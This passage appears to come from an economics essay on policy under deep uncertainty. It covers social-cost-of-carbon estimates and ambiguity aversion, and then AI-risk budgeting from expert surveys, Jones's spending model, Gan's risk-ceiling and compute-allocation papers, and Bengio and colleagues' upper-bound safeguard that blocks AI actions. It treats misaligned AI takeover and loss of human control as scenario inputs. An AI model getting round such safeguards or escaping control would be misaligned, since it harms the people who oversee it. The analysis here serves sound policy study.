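The US government has used averages since its first common estimates in 2010. An interagency group ran three models, including DICE, 10,000 times for each of five scenarios of growth and emissions, and gave every model and scenario equal weight. It cut off climate sensitivity at 10°C, so the extreme values that worried Weitzman played no part. The group published the mean at three discount rates and, as a warning of worse-than-expected damage, the 95th percentile at one of them. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) gives these figures for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030, in 2020 dollars:

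| Summary | Discount rate | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | $19 |
| Mean | 3% | $62 |
| Mean | 2.5% | $89 |
| 95th percentile | 3% | $187 |

The 95th percentile of the social cost of carbon is three times the mean at the same discount rate. But halving the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% raises the mean almost fivefold, so the choice of discount rate matters at least as much as the choice between the mean and the 95th percentile.

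Each administration has changed the method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%, which gave costs of $1 to $8 a tonne in a 2019 rule. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new global estimates for 2030, from $140 a tonne at a discount rate of 2.5% to $380 at 1.5%. At 2.5%, the new figure was 57% higher than the interagency group's. The EPA recommended only mean values and did not include a 95th percentile with them.

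The EPA drew on the same research as *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂* (Rennert and colleagues, 2022). The paper's mean estimate was $185 a tonne at a discount rate of 2%, and 90% of its simulations gave between $44 and $413. At a discount rate of 3%, the mean was $80. The discount rate varies with economic growth, so a dollar of damage counts for more in simulations where people turn out poorer. The mean therefore includes some aversion to bad outcomes.

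*Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon Due to Structural Model Variation and Uncertainties* (Moore and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,823 published estimates with a survey of experts on which kinds of model are best. The resulting mean is $283 a tonne, and the middle half of the distribution lies between $97 and $369. A lognormal curve with those quartiles has a median of about $190. The mean is about 50% higher than that, a much smaller gap than in Tol's 2005 distribution.

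The federal government no longer has an official figure for the social cost of carbon. In a May 2025 memorandum, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires and not to put a monetary value on the damage, even where they count emissions. His reason was that the uncertainties "are too great", and he listed eight, including future economic growth, new technology, the discount rate and how far human emissions are changing the climate.

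Weitzman drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of uncertainty, because he saw the least certain outcomes as the strongest reason for caution. Publishing a range would solve the problem Clark rightly identifies, that a single dollar figure can look more precise than it is. An agency that leaves climate damage out of its cost-benefit total in effect counts that damage as zero, which is far below the mean of every distribution described here and below the bottom of Rennert and colleagues' 90% range.

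Agencies soon followed the new policy. That June, the EPA proposed to repeal limits on carbon from power plants without putting a value on the climate damage (Chemnick 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026, the agency also repealed its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. Some states are still interested in the social cost of carbon. The new energy plan from Virginia's governor includes language on it (Pope 2026, *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*).

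Canada adopted the EPA's new estimates in 2023, while they were still in draft. Germany's environment agency recommended €300 for a tonne emitted in 2024 if the welfare of future people counts for slightly less than that of people today, and €880 if it counts equally. Since 2009, Britain has based its carbon values on the cost of meeting its emissions targets instead of on estimates of damage. Under its 2021 guidance, the central value for 2020 was £241 a tonne, with low and high values 50% below and above it. Appraisals don't have to average over catastrophes under this approach, because Parliament already decided how much risk to accept when it set the targets.

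### Ambiguity aversion in climate models

All these means treat uncertainty about which climate model is right like any other uncertainty. Weitzman thought this was enough, because ordinary expected utility already produces a strong aversion to unknown tails. Other economists have built ambiguity aversion into climate models, usually with the smooth rule, which gives extra weight to the models that predict the worst outcomes.

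The effect depends mostly on how much the models disagree about total losses. Suppose three climate models are equally credible. The table gives each model's predicted loss, as a share of consumption, and its social cost of carbon. The ambiguity-averse planner multiplies each model's credence by exp(10 × loss), then rescales the results so they sum to one. All the numbers are invented.

| Damage function | First model | Second model | Third model | Mean cost | Ambiguity-averse cost |
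|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1%, $20 | 2%, $40 | 3%, $60 | $40 | $41 |
| Steep | 1%, $20 | 5%, $100 | 24%, $480 | $200 | $398 |

The same attitude to ambiguity raises the carbon cost by 3% in one case and doubles it in the other.

Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal found this pattern in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2013). They put a set of competing distributions for climate sensitivity into a version of DICE and applied the smooth rule. Ambiguity aversion added little to the value of cutting emissions under DICE's own damage function, but it could add a great deal under one that rises steeply at high temperatures.

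In *Ambiguous Tipping Points* (2016), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger model a policymaker who does not know where climate tipping points lie and is averse to that ambiguity. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which the climate changes abruptly and irreversibly. The aversion changes both the value of making a tipping point less likely and the value of being better prepared if one occurs. In the simulations, it raised the best carbon tax only slightly.

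In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (2017), Loïc Berger, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni used experts' estimates of the chance of climate catastrophes. They found that uncertainty about models justifies more abatement, mainly because of how abatement affects the disagreement between experts. Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 25% without abatement. If abatement lowers these to 2% and 4%, it removes most of the disagreement, and an ambiguity-averse planner values it more than its average effect suggests. If it lowers them to 0% and 23%, the disagreement grows, and the planner values it less than its average effect suggests.

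In *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* (2020), Michael Barnett, William Brock and Lars Peter Hansen separate random variation within a model from doubt about which model is best and from the possibility that every model is wrong. Their planner shifts probability towards the worse cases. The social cost of carbon is then the expected damage plus a charge for uncertainty, whose size depends on how far she shifts the probabilities. They suggest checking whether the shifted probabilities are still plausible given the evidence, which gives others something specific to dispute. They present their numbers as an illustration, not a recommended carbon price.

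## AI policy: expert surveys, budgets and risk limits

Nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes, so people who set AI policy rely heavily on surveys of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and their mean estimate was above 10%.

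### What a survey's median measures

Each survey respondent gives one probability, which by the law of total probability is the mean of her own distribution over the risk. The survey's median is therefore a median of these means, not the median of any one person's distribution. If 100 people with the planner's three-world beliefs answered the survey, they would all say 4.66%. The survey's median would then be 4.66%, although each person's own median is 0.1%.

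Now suppose each of the 100 respondents is certain of a figure, and 60 say 0.1%, 30 say 2% and 10 say 40%. The survey's median is 0.1%, but its mean is still 4.66%. A government that thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should put the risk at 4.66% in both cases. The median differs only because the respondents now disagree with each other instead of each being unsure.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives an example from the same survey. The median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap is reasonable, because businesses take time to adopt new technology. But framing the same question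 differently also moved the dates by 10 to 15 years.

The economist Danial Lashkari raises similar doubts about the survey's risk figures in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025). He lists several biases that might affect them, including overconfidence and a tendency to compress probabilities towards the middle of the scale, which would inflate small risks. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

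### A newer panel

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming no new safety measures and then assuming "pragmatic" ones.

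| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with the measures, all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

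These figures are means across the panel. Saeri and colleagues note that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, so a few high answers may have raised the means well above the medians. Each risk received between 34 and 163 answers because experts rated only risks in their own fields. People who volunteer for such a study may also be more worried than their colleagues. The 24 figures can't be added together because the risks overlap.

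These estimates also aren't comparable with estimates of extinction, because a loss of $100 billion is a far smaller disaster. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Forecasters in one of those tournaments put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

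The difference between the table's two columns is more useful to a spender than either column alone. Taking ten percentage points off the chance of losing at least $100 billion is worth at least $10 billion. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safety measures vague, so experts may have imagined quite different ones, and nobody estimated what they would cost.

### Jones's spending model

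Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to turn such probabilities into a budget. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

In his model, a typical person spends a share s of her income on AI safety for T years. At the end of that period, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. She chooses s to maximize

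u(1 − s) + [1 − δ(s)]βV,

where u is the utility of what she consumes in the meantime, V is the value of the rest of her life, β is a discount factor and δ(s) is the risk. Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αs).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and does so faster when α is larger. Jones sets α from the fraction ξ of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on safety, which gives α = −T ln(1 − ξ).

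The best share is the one at which another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the safety it could buy. Economists call this the first-order condition. With Jones's utility function, it is

(1 − s)⁻² = αφδ₀βV exp(−αs).

The left side is the value of a little more consumption, which rises as people give up more of it. The right side is the value of a little more safety spending, which falls as the easier risk reductions run out. If the right side is below 1 when s is zero, the best budget is zero.

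| Quantity | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk is resolved, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones treats every value in each range as equally likely. At the central values, he lowers the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption because people will be ten years older when the risk is resolved. Discounting lowers it further to 122. The condition becomes (1 − s)⁻² = 4.23 exp(−6.93s), which gives spending of 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

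The budget is smaller both when spending works badly and when it works very well. If a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2%. If it would remove 80%, the best share is 12.5%, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

### The cost of ten years' spending

The 15.8% figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. Jones's value of life assumes average consumption of $56,000 a year, and 15.8% of that for ten years is about $88,000 per person. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person.

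The cause is a mismatch of units in the paper's March 2025 draft. The draft measures the value of life in years of consumption, but gives the utility of a ten-year period the weight of a single year. Multiplying the left side of the first-order condition by T corrects this. When T is 10, the correction has the same effect on the budget as dividing the risk by ten, so the 15.8% budget is right for a risk of 10%, not 1%.

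| Risk without spending | Best share in the draft | Best share with all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the other quantities at their central values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones concluded that people should spend at least 1% of GDP in most cases even if they care only about themselves. After the correction, that conclusion does not hold for most of his range of risks, but it does hold for the 5% and 10% medians in Grace and colleagues' survey. If people also care modestly about future people, which Jones represents by tripling the value of life, a 1% risk justifies spending 2.7% of GDP.

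The choice of summary can therefore determine whether any spending is justified. If the danger came within ten years, the geometric mean of odds that Bates calculated, 1.6%, would justify spending nothing, while the arithmetic mean of the same forecasts, 9.65%, would justify spending 15.5% of GDP.

### One budget for unknown parameters

Jones also drew all five quantities at random from their ranges, 10 million times, and found the best share for each draw. The average was 8.1% of GDP. The best share was zero in 33.1% of draws and at least 1% in 65.1%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. (These figures, and the rest of this subsection, use the draft's units. For a ten-year period, they are correct for risks ten times as high.)

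The 8.1% is the average budget of planners who each learn the true values before choosing. A government has to choose one share without knowing them, so it should average the benefit of spending over all the possibilities and then find the best share. If the quantities are independent and the period is ten years, the condition becomes

(1 − s)⁻² = E[φ] × E[δ₀] × E[βV] × E[α exp(−αs)].

The first three averages on the right are 0.5, 1% and 122, whose product is 0.61. For Jones's range of ξ, the last average is very nearly 10/[0.99(1 + 10s)²]. Taking square roots of both sides gives (1 + 10s)/(1 − s) = 2.48, so s is 11.9%. With Jones's rounded value of 120 instead of 122, s is 11.7%. If the period also varies from five to 20 years, as in his simulations, the best single share is about 10.6%, still well above 8.1%.

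The risk without spending, δ₀, affects this budget only through its mean. A government that is sure the risk is 1% should spend the same amount as one that thinks anything from 0 to 2% is equally likely. φ and the value of life also affect the budget only through their means, but effectiveness, α, does not, because it is inside the exponential. The whole fall from 15.8% to 11.9% therefore comes from uncertainty about how well spending works.

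| What the government is unsure of | Best share at the average value | Average of the two best shares | Best single share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk is 0 or 2% | 15.8% | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| Whether a year's GDP removes 20% or 80% of the removable risk | 15.8% | 9.9% | 11.6% |

Averaging the best shares gives too low a budget in both rows. In the first row, the reason is diminishing returns. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best share by less than half, which is too little to offset the zero share in the other case.

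In 33.1% of draws, the best share to spend on safety is zero. That percentage resembles a share of safe worlds and is no better as a guide to spending. A government that could tell it was in one of those draws would spend nothing, but one that can't tell should still choose the single share.

The result also depends on Jones's assumption that the size of the risk is independent of the fraction spending can remove. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, and spending can remove 75% of the lower risk but only 25% of the higher one. The average risk and the average removable fraction are the same as before, but the covariance between risk and removable fraction is now negative, and the best single share falls from 15.8% to 12.7%.

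### Ambiguity, learning and slower development

Lashkari suggested several extensions to the paper, including using maxmin to allow for ambiguity aversion. A maxmin planner who is unsure only of δ₀ acts as if it were 2%, which raises her spending to 23.2% of GDP in the draft's units. But if she is also unsure of φ, which can be zero in Jones's ranges, the worst case is a 2% risk that no amount of money can reduce, so she spends nothing.

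He also pointed out that Jones's planner chooses only once, whereas a real government learns about the danger as it adopts the technology. He sketched a model in which people choose their use of AI and their safety spending each period, using what they have learned so far. The model draws on work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that delaying a new technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

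Lashkari doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect that pace. He put all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP at the time, and US spending on climate mitigation at between 0.6% and 1.2%. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been many times larger than all AI investment. At that scale, slowing the industry might well be cheaper than more research.

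### Promising a limit on risk

Jones gives equal weight to every level of effectiveness from 0 to 99%, but has no evidence for doing so. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote two papers in November 2026 that don't use such weights. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) looks for rules that work at every level of safety-research productivity that a regulator can't rule out.

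The paper's scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. The 75% is the group's judgment, not an estimate from data. Others give lower figures. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

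The regulator wants to promise that the hazard, the rate at which catastrophe threatens at any moment, will not exceed 4.9% a month across three companies. It also wants to promise that no advance in capability will come more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. It limits the delay because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Safety research builds up knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard by exp(−S). Without it, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach ln 57, or 4.05. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan uses another of the group's judgments, that the risk would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumes that this would work like a 12-month pause in development at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual level, and chooses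 the productivity at which the pause cuts the risk to 40%. At that productivity, a lab that used all its computing power for safety research would add 0.236 to S each month. It has at most 30 months, so the lowest productivity at which any rule could keep both promises is 4.05/(0.236 × 30), or 0.57, times the fitted value.

This minimum leaves no computing power for developing the AI. Gan therefore tests a practical policy, in which the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to keep to the schedule, and can put the rest into safety.

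| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, relative to the fitted value | Can she make both promises? | Loss of AI services to customers over five years | Remaining risk at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

(The last row uses a cheaper version of the policy, with 7.5 months of safety research at the start.)

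Like maxmin, this approach depends on which possibilities the regulator includes. If productivity might be arbitrarily close to zero, she can't promise any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. Evidence that rules out the lowest values is therefore very valuable, because it can let her promise a ceiling she otherwise couldn't, or spend less to keep one she already could.

Gan reports that the productivity thresholds stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, but this is because the paper lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 4.9% a month and the full-speed risk were 25%, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. The ceiling alone is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because a hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The remaining risk in the table is much lower because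 the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power have the opposite weakness, because they make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. In one example, a rule cuts the share for developing AI from 50% to 7.7% and raises the share for safety to 25%. If safety research turns out to achieve nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer using dangerous models.

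### Keeping regret small

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same scenario but asks whether computing power for safety research should come from customers, who would get fewer AI services, or from developing stronger AI. The regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If she knows how safety research works, the best rule that takes computing power only from customers, and uses more of it early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a similar rule cuts it to 14%.

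Gan then supposes that the regulator doesn't know how safety research works, and lists 13 possibilities. For example, research might be unusually weak, its results might not carry over to stronger models, or it might also speed up AI development. The regulator has to choose fixed shares of computing power in advance. She uses minimax regret, where regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares for the possibility that turns out to be true.

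The best overall rule depends on whether customers can use the computing power freed when development ends. If they can, the rule gives 50% to development, 14.5% to safety and the rest to customers, and its largest regret is 5.90 percentage points. If they can't, development gets 41% and safety 14%, and the largest regret is 4.86 points. Nearly all of this regret comes from the possibilities in which safety research also speeds up development. In each of the other ten possibilities, the overall rule is at most 0.15 points worse than the best rule for that possibility.

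A rule can have little regret and still leave a high risk. In one case, where the danger continues after development is finished, the rule for when customers can use the freed computing power leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99.98% at full speed. Its regret is zero because no alternative on Gan's list does better within the budget. Gan also notes that differences in probability shrink when every option is close to 100%, so a regulator who measured regret by the total hazard might choose differently.

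The two papers use the same scenario but differ on what the regulator most needs to learn, because they give her different goals. Under the ceiling and deadline, she most needs to know how productive safety research is. Under minimax regret, learning whether productivity is low leaves her largest regret at 5.90 points, while learning whether safety research speeds up development cuts it to zero. Productivity determines whether she can keep a promise about the level of risk, but it hardly affects the best way to divide computing power.

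### Should policy use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use such figures at all. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a well-tested theory or a record of good judgment. There is no set of past cases like an AI catastrophe, and no theory of society as reliable as the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. A good record on short-term questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict rare events decades away. In their view, precise-looking numbers make speculation seem more reliable than it is.

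The evidence in this section supports much of their case. Estimates vary by orders of magnitude, question wording changes the answers, and Gan's 75% is one group's judgment. Scoring rules also barely penalize a forecaster who overestimates a very small risk tenfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Aryeh Englander replied in a comment that he could accept this. But he argued that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would make the danger worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor had also suggested.

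Their standard also favours low estimates over high ones. The planner's programme to remove a tenth of the risk is worth $4.66 billion in expectation. If it costs $1 billion, it loses $0.9 billion in the 0.1% world, so it fails the standard unless its other benefits are worth at least that much. Someone who applies the standard therefore chooses as if she were certain to be in the safest world. This does no harm when a measure pays for itself anyway, as better protection against hackers might. But for a costly measure whose only benefit is to prevent catastrophe, the standard treats the risk as if it were close to zero.

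*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, defends stating beliefs as probabilities because others can then check who has predicted AI progress well. It also recommends using probabilities alongside scenario planning. The argument about checking holds for questions that will be settled in a few years but is weaker for extinction, since nobody could score the forecast afterwards.

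Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, not as exact figures to optimize around, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They note that officials often ignore forecasts because they can't tell from a figure such as 20% whether anything they do would change it. Sarma and colleagues would rather ask forecasters how the probability depends on each available policy, which the planner needs to know to calculate her marginal risk reduction. For decisions that can wait, they recommend flexible plans with clear triggers for reconsidering them, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

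This works well for preparations that cost little until someone needs them. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on each scenario, and for that it needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

### Cautious upper bounds

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed judging an AI system's actions by an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a best estimate. Their proposal applies to single actions, not public budgets. Before the system acts, a safeguard searches the theories of the world that are still plausible given the data for the one that gives the action the highest probability of harm. That probability is the upper bound, and the safeguard blocks the action if it is above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the true probability of harm is very likely to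 be below the bound. The true theory has to be among those the safeguard searches, and its initial probability must not have been too low.

The bound depends on how much credence a world needs to count as plausible. If the planner kept every world with at least 5% credence, her bound would be 40%. If she required 15%, she would drop the worst world and her bound would be 2%, below her mean risk of 4.66%. Splitting the worst world into many versions, each with a tiny credence, would have the same effect. A bound meant to be cautious can therefore fall below the mean, as an upper percentile can.

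Risk bounds are better suited to judging single actions than to setting budgets. Blocking a safe action usually does little harm, because the system can do something else. But a budget set by the worst plausible theory has the same faults as maxmin.

The guarantee also fails if nobody has thought of the true theory. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see this as the central difficulty in assessing AI risk. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is. With AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong, so they can't assign probabilities to the harms they haven't identified.

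Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive.

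In their model, the expected loss is the rate of harmful events multiplied by their average cost. Suppose the AI accidents on record happen once every ten years and cost $1 billion each, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. If a team then imagines a $100 billion disaster and underwriters put its chance at 1% a year, the expected loss rises to $1.1 billion a year. An estimate based only on past accidents would have missed more than 90% of that. Writing out the details of a frightening scenario can also lower an estimate, by showing how many unlikely things would have to happen for it to come true.
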